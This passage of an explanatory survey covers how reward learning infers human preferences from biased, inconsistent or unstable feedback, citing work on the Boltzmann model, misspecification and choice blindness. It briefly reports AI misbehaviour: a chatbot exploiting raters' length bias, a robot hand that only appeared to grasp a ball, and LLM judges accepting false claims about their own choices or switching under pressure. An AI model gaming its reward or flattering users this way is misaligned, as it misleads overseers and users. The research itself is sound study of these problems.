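More data cannot help, because the theorem already assumes the learner knows the person's policy perfectly. And whatever the learner does, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour would make its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

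### Whether simplicity can break the tie

A planner that ignores what the person wants is absurd, and scientists often avoid absurd explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann tested this remedy by measuring an explanation's complexity as the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They found that some absurd explanations are extremely simple:

- The person wants nothing and would behave this way regardless.
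- The person wants to do exactly what they do, and does it perfectly.
- The person wants to avoid exactly what they do, and always picks the worst option.

Any full explanation has to generate the person's policy, so its program cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. Each of these three explanations adds only a few lines of code to that program, so it is about as short as an explanation can be.

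Favoring simple explanations also fails to separate a sensible explanation from its exact reverse. The choices of a person who wants good replies and mostly succeeds in choosing them also fit a person who wants bad replies and mostly fails. Written as a program, the second explanation is almost as simple as the first, since it needs only two extra minus signs, one for the reward and one for the planner.

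Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify how much of each action is due to bias. People disagree about that, both between cultures and within them. The negative result does not depend on this conjecture, because even if the sensible explanation were as simple as any other, choosing the simplest explanation would not rule out its reverse.

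In the length example, a preference for simpler explanations could even favour the wrong answer. A common simplicity prior halves the probability of an explanation for each extra bit in its program. If marking the effect of length as a bias takes one extra bit, the prior favours "raters want fuller replies" by 2 to 1, and the comparisons will never change those odds.

A critic could reject some of the argument's premises. Program length depends on the programming language, and in a contrived language the true explanation could be a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict the claim to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as adding a minus sign add little length. This seems fair, since anyone who designed a language to favour the right answer would already need to know that answer. They also considered counting a program's running time, which does not remove the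 problem, and requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex. Equal complexity would exclude the three absurd explanations above, but a sensible explanation and its reverse would both pass.

The theorem also uses only behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob, who is betting confidently. She has a strong hand and calls his bet. She may want to win money and, judging by the cards, expect to win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and, judging by his confidence, expect to lose. Her call is consistent with both goals, even though they are opposites. Someone who could read Alice's thought process might see whether she was estimating her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. But they would need to know what each part of the process represents, which is much harder for a brain than for a labelled computer program.

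In practice, the most important premise is that any planner is allowed. People constantly infer each other's wishes and often agree, so they must share assumptions about how wishes lead to actions. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and think a small number might be enough. The noisily rational model is one such assumption. With β above zero, it rules out a person who wants bad replies and keeps failing to choose them, but it also rules out any systematic bias.

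### What explicit bias models assume

A developer who wants to allow for bias needs an assumption weaker than noisy rationality but strong enough to separate bias from preference. One option is to specify the form of the bias in advance. Armstrong and Mindermann describe work, including a 2016 paper, in which Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman use Bayesian inference to estimate people's preferences together with specific biases, such as planning only a short way ahead.

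Another of those biases is hyperbolic discounting, in which the value of a reward falls steeply at first and then more slowly as the delay grows. Suppose a person divides the value of a reward by 1 plus the delay in days. If offered 5 today or 8 tomorrow, they compare 5 with 4 and choose the 5. If offered 5 in ten days or 8 in eleven, they compare 0.45 with 0.67 and choose the 8. Someone who discounted each day by the same factor would make the same choice both times, so the reversal is evidence of the bias.

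The inference works because this bias produces a pattern that the preferences the model allows cannot, but a constant bonus for length does not. The inference also assumes that the prizes are worth the same on both dates, which matters because someone who urgently needs money today would show the same reversal without any bias.

Another approach is to learn the bias from data. Rohin Shah, Noah Gundotra, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan tried this in 2019, using demonstrations from many similar tasks, and concluded that it is difficult without prior knowledge. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss a 2019 submission of the same kind, which assumed that the planner is close to noisily rational and that the learner can first study the planner through supervised learning on examples where the reward is known.

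In the length example, a developer could use tasks with known rewards to separate bias from preference, provided the bias is equally strong across tasks. Suppose raters choose between answers to arithmetic questions, where a longer answer is no better, and length still adds 1.0 to the log-odds that an answer is chosen. On open-ended questions, length adds 1.6. The developer could then treat 1.0 as bias and 0.6 as a real preference. But if raters rely on length more when they cannot check the answer, the whole 1.6 might be bias.

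#### Habits that persist within a person

The noisily rational model treats each choice as a fresh draw, so it cannot represent a person who makes the same mistake every day. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, instead assume that a person draws a whole policy and then sticks to it. The probability of a policy is proportional to

exp(β × expected total reward of the policy)

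Laidlaw and Dragan give the example of a commuter who has taken the slower route A to work for four days. If the reward is known to depend only on route length, the noisily rational model still predicts the faster route B on day five. Their model instead learns from the earlier days.

In a simplified version with two routes, suppose B is better by 1, β is 1, and people follow their habit 90% of the time. The probability that someone's habit is to take A starts at 27%. Each trip by A multiplies the odds of that habit by 9, so after four trips the odds are about 2,400 to 1. The habit model then predicts a 90% chance of A on day five, while the noisily rational model still predicts 27%.

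Laidlaw and Dragan tested their model on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup. The noisily rational model predicted players' moves no better than random guessing in any of the three kitchens. Their model did nearly as well as one trained on many recordings of human play, although it used only the earlier moves from the same game, which lasted less than three minutes.

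The experiment shows that when we know what people are trying to do, their mistakes are consistent enough to predict. The ambiguity returns when we have to infer unknown rewards, which Laidlaw and Dragan left to future work. If we do not know that the commuter wants the shortest route, four trips along A suggest that they simply like A.

#### What evaluators believe they are judging

Some apparent biases come from mistakes about the facts. In one early experiment, people rated a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. They sometimes gave good ratings when the hand was only between the camera and the ball, because on video it seemed to be holding the ball. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes interpreting such feedback as a judgment of the behaviour that evaluators believed they saw.

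The theory describes behaviour by its features. An evaluator's rating is a weighted sum of how strongly they believe each feature is present, where each weight is how much they value that feature. The true value applies the same weights to the features actually present. Given the evaluator's beliefs, the machine can solve for the weights and apply them to what really happened.

One of their examples concerns computer code with a security flaw that the evaluator may miss. The ratings below are an illustration:

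| Code | Real features | Features the evaluator sees | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | Works, has a flaw | Works | 5 |
| Program 2 | Works, has a flaw | Works, has a flaw | −3 |

The rating of Program 1 shows that working code is worth 5 to the evaluator. The rating of Program 2 then shows that a flaw is worth −8. The machine can infer that Program 1 is really worth −3, although the evaluator gave it 5. Without Program 2, the ratings would fit any weight for flaws, including a positive one.

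Lang and Forré prove that this works in general when the features evaluators believe they see are varied enough. They are varied enough if the real features of every possible behaviour can be written as a weighted sum of the believed features of the examples shown. The machine does not need an exact model of the evaluator's beliefs. It can use a broader model if that model can reproduce every combination of ratings and true values that the real one allows, and if the ratings still leave only one answer. Broader models make the first condition easier to meet and the second harder. Lang and Forré suggest building them from large pretrained AI models, but their results are purely theoretical.

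An evaluator who noticed the flaw in Program 1 and did not care would give it the same rating of 5 as one who missed it. The belief model has to specify whether the evaluator noticed, so it replaces an assumption about bias with one about beliefs. This can be an improvement, because developers can check beliefs more directly, for instance by asking evaluators whether the program is secure. A belief model would help correct for raters choosing longer replies if they wrongly believe those replies are more thorough, but not if they are drawn to length itself.

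### What a wrong user model costs

People's choices can be more informative when they are biased than when they are perfectly rational, provided the bias is modeled correctly. A rater who never errs picks the better reply whether it is better by 0.5 or by 5, so the choices show only the ranking. A noisily rational rater with β = 1 picks it 62% of the time when the difference is 0.5 and 99% of the time when it is 5, so repeated choices also show the size of the difference.

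In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found that systematic biases can make a person's reward easier to infer. They simulated eight kinds of departure from rationality, including optimism, short-sightedness and random error, in small artificial environments. A robot that knew the exact bias then inferred the simulated person's reward. With enough data, seven of the eight kinds led to better inferences than perfect rationality did, at least at some strength.

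In a driving simulation, a car had to merge into traffic, and the robot had to identify which of four reward functions the driver was using. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever their reward function. Those who planned only three or five steps ahead drove off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and merged otherwise.

| Steps the driver planned ahead | Typical probability the robot gave to the true reward |
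|---|---|
| 3 | 50% |
| 5 | 44% |
| 7 | 25% |

(The probabilities are geometric means. Guessing would give 25%.)

The advantage disappeared when the robot wrongly assumed that a biased person was noisily rational. It could then do worse than if it had ignored the person's behaviour and kept its prior. For example, a short-sighted person may head for a small reward nearby because they do not consider a larger one further away. The robot then becomes wrongly confident that the nearby reward is almost as large as the distant one.

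The robot often did much better when it assumed the right kind of bias, even at the wrong strength. Mistaking one form of short-sightedness for another also did less harm than assuming noisy rationality. But Chan and colleagues say the robot still needs a precise model to learn more from a biased person than from a rational one. All of the people in their experiments were simulated, because the researchers would have had no independent way to know real people's true rewards.

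#### Which errors the noisily rational model tolerates

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which errors are harmless, assuming unlimited data. The answer depends on what the learned reward is for. If it only has to identify the best behaviour, the noisily rational model works for any person who, in every situation, takes the best action more often than any other and has some chance of taking each of the others, whatever the exact probabilities are.

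A length bias may or may not change which reply the model ranks first. If reply B is better by 1.5 and A's extra length is worth 1.0 to raters, 62% of them still pick B, and the model correctly ranks B first. If B is better by only 0.5, most raters pick A, and the model gets the order wrong.

If the learned reward has to rank all possible policies correctly, the model of the person can be wrong only about β. A mistake about how much the person discounts the future can make the learned reward wrong even about which behaviour is best. Suppose a noisily rational person with β = 1 can have 5 now or 8 one step later, and halves the value of anything one step away. The person then compares 5 with 4 and takes the 5 in 73% of cases. A learner that assumes the person discounts the later reward by only 1% will infer from the same 73% that this reward is worth 4.04 instead of 8. It will then recommend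 taking the 5, although the 8 would be better with so little discounting.

Skalse and Abate prove similar results for mistakes about how actions affect the environment and for almost any natural model of behaviour. These results are strict because they require the best policies to be exactly right. Skalse and Abate expect a small mistake about discounting to produce similar policies, but do not analyse how similar.

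#### When a small model error stays small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied how much errors in the user model affect the inferred reward. They measured a model's error by its KL divergence from real behaviour, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between the real and the assumed probability of each action. The divergence is zero when the real and assumed probabilities match.

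Their first result is that when actions can vary continuously, a model can be almost perfect in every situation and still lead to a reward that is badly wrong. For example, a rater might move a slider to 0.6137. The assumed model spreads probability smoothly over the slider, but people with one particular preference might be a million times more likely than it predicts to stop extremely close to 0.6137. The range is so narrow that their overall behaviour hardly differs from the model's predictions. Yet the rater's answer is overwhelming evidence of that preference, and a learner using the assumed model will miss it.

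For any dataset, Hong and colleagues can construct a person of this kind. The construction depends on placing the oddity exactly where the data fall, which they consider unlikely in practice. They therefore add a smoothness condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, it means that if an action becomes less likely as some part of the reward increases, it cannot become more likely again as that part increases further. Under this condition,

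average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × model error

where c measures how sharply the probabilities respond to changes in the reward. Since the left side is squared, halving the guaranteed limit on the reward error requires a model with a quarter of the error.

The length example behaves similarly. Suppose two replies are equally good, one is longer, and the developer's model leaves out the length bias. With a bias of 1.0, the model error is 0.11 and the reward model overvalues length by 1.0. With a bias of 0.1, the model error is 0.0012 and the reward model overvalues length by 0.1. The chatbot may still exploit the smaller mistake, because training could make its replies much longer than any that raters saw. Hong and colleagues limit the error in the reward rather than in the resulting behaviour, because some new environments can magnify a small error.

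The researchers also collected attempts at a moon-landing game from ten people. The players tended not to allow enough for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a network to imitate them, then tried user models that ranged from a near-perfect player to this imitation. As the models came closer to the human behaviour, the error in the inferred reward fell. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one game in which the only unknown was a single number, the position of the landing pad.

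### How the pessimistic and optimistic results fit together

These results are compatible because they allow the real person to differ from the assumed model in different ways. Armstrong and Mindermann set no limit on the difference, so any reward remains possible. Hong and colleagues' optimistic result requires the difference to be small and smooth. It also assumes that a correct user model would identify one reward, which excludes the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

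A developer who wants to rely on the optimistic result therefore has to know that the model is close to the truth, and good predictions are not enough to show this. In the table at the start of this section, all four explanations predict the raters' choices perfectly but disagree about whether A or B is the better reply. The model error in Hong and colleagues' formula measures how far real behaviour differs from what the model predicts for a person who has the true reward, so measuring it requires cases where the true reward is known.

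The tasks in which developers know what people want are mostly games, arithmetic questions and others with a clear goal. Developers can use these tasks to find out what kind of bias people have, which according to Chan and colleagues is often the most important thing to get right. They then have to assume that people show the same bias when judging replies that have no answer key. This is a much weaker assumption than perfect rationality. Evidence from several known tasks can make it more plausible, but people's choices in the new task cannot confirm it.

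### Training raters to fit the model

A developer can try to make raters behave more like the model of them, instead of improving the model. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using a game in which a vehicle loses a point for each move, gains a point for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. Participants learned these rules, then compared short clips of the vehicle's path.

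The researchers considered two main models of how people compare clips. In the partial-return model, people prefer the clip that earns more points. In the regret model, they prefer the clip with better decisions, meaning moves that give up less of the score the vehicle could still achieve. Suppose the vehicle starts ten moves from its destination. In one clip, it makes three moves away from the destination and collects two coins, scoring −1. In the other, it makes three moves towards the destination, scoring −3. The first clip earns 2 points more, but it leaves the vehicle thirteen moves from the destination instead of seven, so the best possible final score is 36, compared with 40 for the second clip. The partial-return model therefore predicts that people prefer the first clip, while the regret model predicts that they prefer the second.

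The researchers tried three ways of bringing people closer to one model or the other.

| Method | Did choices fit the target model better? |
|---|---|
| Show each clip's points or regret on the screen | Yes, for both models |
| Teach people to calculate points or regret | Yes, for both models |
| Change the wording of the question | Only for some models and settings |

Showing people the numbers was the simplest test, with about 40 people in each group. It led to better learned rewards in most comparisons, but developers cannot use it in practice because it requires the true reward. Teaching is more realistic. With ten people in each group, it led to better rewards under the regret model. Under the partial-return model, the learned rewards were comparatively poor, even though people's choices fit the model better. Closer agreement with a model therefore does not guarantee a better reward.

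Teaching people the partial-return model in the delivery game moved their choices towards it when they then judged clips from a new spaceship game, but teaching the regret model did not. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue, since regret is harder to calculate and the regret group reported more difficulty concentrating. That group also had less room to improve, because untrained people already fit the regret model better than trained people fit the partial-return model. A developer might therefore do better to choose the model that people follow naturally.

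In all of these experiments, the researchers told participants what to value, so training could change how people turned the game's rewards into choices without changing the rewards themselves. Raters of chatbot replies, however, bring their own preferences. If a developer trained them to ignore length, their choices would probably fit a model without a length bias much better. But those choices would look the same whether the training had stopped length from misleading the raters or had removed their real preference for fuller replies from the data.

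## Whether there is a stable preference behind the answer

Even if a developer knew exactly how people's answers go wrong, correcting them would still require a belief or preference behind each answer to recover. Inverting Bayes' theorem assumes that the user knew something before seeing the display. The choice formula assumes that each reply has a value to the annotator, and a flip model assumes that the annotator meant to give the opposite label. Horter and colleagues explicitly assume that people hold true preferences, which a cognitive bias can hide.

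The assumption that a stable preference lies behind the answer is safest in the slider study by Daee and colleagues, because researchers can use new reviews to check whether a word helps predict ratings. There is no similar check for which of two tactful replies a person wants.

### Answers without a preference

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) challenge the premise that a stable preference lies behind each answer in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They write a person's preference about an item as 1, 0 or ∅, where ∅ means the person has none. People with no preference often answer anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Philip Converse found in 1964 that many people who answered the same political question twice, months apart, gave almost unrelated answers. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

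Other answers express a constructed preference, which a person forms during the task from whatever consideration stands out. Such an answer carries some information about what the person cares about, but it may change if the question is worded differently. A stable preference should produce the same answer on another day or with different wording.

To look for these cases, Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM for people who had scored similar material twice and given scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They began with 136 pairs of scores, but in more than half the two replies were not identical, so different scores could be sensible. They kept the 44 cases in which the same model had given the same reply, and classified them by hand.

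| Classification | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No preference | 25 | A routine reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
| Error in doing the task | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's words, scored 47 and 1 |
| Real but unsettled view | 1 | A reply agreeing with a political statement, scored 63 and 85 |

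The scores for "Hello" are hard to explain as a preference. But the researchers put a case in the first group largely because they could not imagine anyone having a preference about such content, so it is no surprise that all 18 greetings and similar exchanges ended up there. They also kept only contradictory scores, so the 44 cases cannot be used to estimate how common non-attitudes are.

Ghafouri and colleagues tested the effect of wording on a second dataset, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated how harmful each of 150 requests to an AI was, from 0 to 100. They identified three pairs of requests that they judged equivalent. Within a pair, 16.7% of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a similar request in other technical terms. That person may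 have had no settled view, or may not have understood the second request, in which case the preference could be stable and the mistake would be about the facts.

Consistency tests also miss people who reliably answer a different question from the one intended. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, each may repeat the same answers when asked again.

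### Whether inconsistent annotators change the result

The most striking figure from Ghafouri and colleagues is that removing the least self-consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests. To get it, they grouped the PluriHarms requests into themes, such as privacy or self-harm. For each person and theme they calculated

inconsistency = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / variance expected in random sets of that person's ratings

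When the annotators were split at the median by consistency, the more consistent half rated requests as 13 points more harmful on average than the other half. If inconsistency were only random error, the two halves should have had about the same average, so no model that treats it as random error would correct for this difference.

However, the measure has a serious weakness because it compares ratings of different requests, which Li and colleagues chose to range from benign to clearly harmful. An annotator who gives 90 to every request about self-harm looks perfectly consistent, but one who distinguishes a question asked out of worry from a dangerous one looks inconsistent. Removing the "inconsistent" annotators may therefore remove some of the most careful ones.

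The 18.6% is also hard to reproduce from the paper's counts. In simulations with five annotators per request, the majority verdict changed for 17 requests when the researchers used only the more consistent half of annotators, and for 11 when they used only the less consistent half. Seventeen of the 150 requests is 11%, and only the sum of the two counts comes close to 18.6%. Verdicts in this dataset are also unusually easy to change, because Li and colleagues deliberately chose many borderline requests. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering annotators this way would produce a better reward model.

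### Choices that people do not recognise

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wenbin Wu tested whether annotators would notice if someone switched their answer. The method comes from earlier experiments on choice blindness, in which people chose the more attractive of two faces, were shown the other one, and often explained why they had chosen it.

In Wu's study, 50 participants each compared 20 pairs of chatbot replies. After some choices, a new page showed one reply under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a reason. Four times per participant, the page showed the reply they had rejected. Participants noticed only 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%, and 39 of the 50 noticed none.

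| What participants wrote after a swap | Share |
|---|---|
| Said that this was not their choice | 9% |
| Gave reasons that fit the reply they had originally chosen | 34.5% |
| Gave reasons that fit the swapped reply | 21% |
| Gave reasons too vague to match either | 35.5% |

These results don't show that 91% of the original choices were arbitrary. The page showed one reply with no label and nothing to compare it with, so participants had to remember which of two unfamiliar texts they had picked. In the second row of the table, participants still described what they had liked about their real choice. Only the third row clearly shows people defending the opposite of their choice. Wu would have had to ask participants to choose again to find out whether their choices were stable, and leaves that to future work.

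Earlier research suggests that swapping people's choices can change what they want. According to Wu, people who unknowingly accepted a swapped face carried the new preference into later choices, and reversing people's answers to political questions shifted their voting intentions. An annotation tool that misreports people's earlier answers could therefore influence their next ones.

Wu also tested fifteen language models as judges. After a model had chosen a reply and given its reasons, the experimenter thanked it for choosing the other one. Nine models accepted the switch at most 1.5% of the time, while the other six accepted it in 4% to 33% of trials. Some relied on their own written reasons to notice the switch. When DeepSeek-R1 had chosen without giving reasons, its acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, although six models still caught nearly every switch in that condition.

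Open disagreement was far more effective than misreporting at changing a model's choice. When the experimenter correctly stated the model's choice but said that the other reply was much better, the median model switched 91% of the time. The models dated from 2024 and 2025, so these rates may not hold for current ones. Still, replacing human annotators with those models would not have given developers more stable preferences.

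### Training on reversed labels

To see how much unstable answers could damage a reward model, Wu reversed between 0% and 50% of the labels in Anthropic's dataset of human judgments, which has about 160,000 training pairs. Wu measured signal as the average amount by which the model scored the preferred reply above the other on test pairs. For a model with 86 million parameters, this gap halved when 16% of labels were reversed. For one with 2 billion, it halved at 33%.

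The share of test pairs that the smaller model ranked correctly fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed and by 4.5 points with 30%. Wu concludes that developers who watch only this figure would miss the damage.

Losing some of the signal is harmless, though. Suppose 95% of annotators prefer reply A. Reversing 16% of the labels at random leaves 81% in favour of A, which halves the log-odds. A well-fitted reward model should then halve A's lead but still rank it first.

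The test's percentages of reversed labels also have to be converted before they apply to people without preferences. Someone who tosses a coin agrees with the original label half the time, so reversing 16% of labels is equivalent to about 33% of answers being coin tosses, and reversing 33% is equivalent to about 65%. On this reading, a third to two-thirds of all answers would have to be random before the signal halved.

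Annotators probably lack a preference mostly on close pairs. Wu found that reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest difference in scores nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest difference left most of it intact. But this test reversed every one of the close pairs, which consistently trains the model in the wrong direction, whereas annotators with no preference would label about half of them correctly.

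### What a choice model infers from no preference

If annotators choose between two replies at random, with equal probability, the choice formula can fit their answers with either equal values for the replies or a β of zero. Both predict a 50% chance for each reply, and with enough answers, fitting the formula correctly shows that annotators favour neither.

When a user with no preference picks A at random, and there is only one answer per pair, the effect of that answer depends on β. At β = 1, the formula counts it as evidence for A. At β = 0, the formula correctly gives it no weight.

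Models usually assign one β to each annotator, but a person can have firm views on some questions and none on others. Suppose an annotator picks the preferred reply 95% of the time on half of the pairs and tosses a coin on the rest. Averaged over all pairs, this looks like someone who is right 72.5% of the time, so a model with a single β multiplies the odds that the chosen reply is the preferred one by 2.6 after every answer. The correct factors are 19 for the first half and 1 for the second. The model therefore discards most of the evidence in the firm answers and treats the coin tosses as weak evidence of a preference.

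Repeating questions can help distinguish noisy answers from the absence of a stable preference, but two answers per pair are not enough. The 68% agreement between repeated answers in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* fits people who choose the response they prefer 80% of the time on every pair. It also fits people who always give the same answer on 36% of pairs and choose at random on the other 64%. Even a third answer would not separate these explanations. With four answers per pair, the first explanation predicts a two-to-two split in 15% of pairs and the second in 24%.

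A low β also does not show why the answers are random. It suggests that the annotator has a preference but expresses it badly, in which case a developer should collect more answers or find a more careful annotator. Neither will help if the annotator has no preference.

Constructed preferences cause a different error because people may all construct them from the same cue. At β = 1, applying the formula to the lopsided choices in the stockings experiment would give identical pairs values that differ by nearly 1.4. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that it can be reasonable to treat someone who prefers A in 75% of contexts as having a weak preference for A. They object that the formula gives the same result when the 75% comes from the order of the options.

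One improvement is to let people decline to choose. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) uses a choice formula that includes ties, and in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* 18% of the usable judgments were "about the same". But a tie can mean either that the person finds the two replies equally good or that they have no view. Slightly improving one reply should settle the choice for someone who finds them exactly equal, but it may not for someone without a view.

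Answers with no preference behind them can do harm if they are left in the data, even when they are completely random. When Wu reversed half of the labels, so that they contained no information, the smaller reward model still tended to score longer replies higher, with a rank correlation of 0.39 between length and score. The scores were close together, but GRPO largely removes their scale, so it could still train a chatbot to write longer replies.

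### Correcting people against their will

One objection to discounting someone's stated choice is that it overrides them. Horter and colleagues acknowledge a risk of paternalism when a language model decides what is true despite explicit feedback. They reply that their method reinterprets answers only in situations where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. They add that mental shortcuts may save people effort, but a chatbot should not learn them and pass them on to users who accept its answers without much question.

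The second part of the reply is somewhat convincing. An annotator helps train a product for other people, so giving the annotator's answer less weight does not restrict the annotator's own life. But it does change whose judgment the chatbot follows, and the first part of the reply has to justify that.

Correcting an annotator's answer makes sense for the Linda problem, where the right answer depends on logic and not on what the annotator prefers. Economists have debated how far this reasoning extends to other choices, under the name "preference purification". *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) accepts it for energy tariffs. If two suppliers sell the same electricity and a customer picks the more expensive one because the tariffs are confusing, the choice is clearly a mistake.

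They contrast this with an experiment on coffee mugs. Students who had just received a mug wanted a median of $7.12 to sell it, while students choosing between a mug and money valued the mug at $3.12. It seems irrational for ownership to more than double a mug's value, but the experiment does not show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low. Similarly, workers ordering a snack for the following week were more likely to choose a Mars bar over an apple if they ordered late in the afternoon, when they were hungry. The time of ordering influenced their choice, but that does not make the apple the right one.

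Many of the questions Horter and colleagues used are more like the mug question than the tariff question. In the promotion budget question, for example, an experiment can measure how far an anchor moves the manager's answer, but not what share the manager truly prefers.

Infante and colleagues also doubt that removing every mistake would always uncover a preference. They imagine a man named Joe who takes cake or fruit, depending on which is at the front of a cafeteria counter, and a double of Joe with the same tastes but perfect information, reasoning and self-control. If the reasons for choosing cake or fruit are not decisive, the double can also take whatever is in front without making an error, so there is no hidden preference for a correction to recover.

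*The econ within or the econ above* defends purification against part of this critique. It relies on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, so it does not need to assume a perfect reasoner hidden inside the person. But the student's valuations of the mug would be coherent at either price, so a developer could not tell from coherence alone which answer to correct.

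Correcting a belief is easier to defend than correcting a preference. Suppose an annotator prefers the reply that names Jacob Zuma as South Africa's president because they wrongly believe he is still in office. A developer who marks the other reply as better changes the annotator's answer but still serves their wish for a true reply. If the annotator knows the facts and chose a reply only because it was shorter, the developer has no such mistake to correct.

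When it is unclear whether an answer reflects a stable preference, the developer can explain the suspected bias and ask the user again. The statistician Leonard Savage found that his own choices between gambles broke the axioms of his theory. After rewriting the gambles as a lottery with a hundred tickets, he revised his choices to fit the axioms. Asking again likewise leaves the correction to the user, which answers the charge of paternalism.

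However, asking raters again can change the preference being measured. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that asking for a preference helps to form it, and that making a choice changes later preferences most when the original ones were weak. A developer who tells raters that they tend to favour long replies may therefore create a new taste for short ones. Telling only a random half of the raters would at least let the developer measure how much this information changes their choices.
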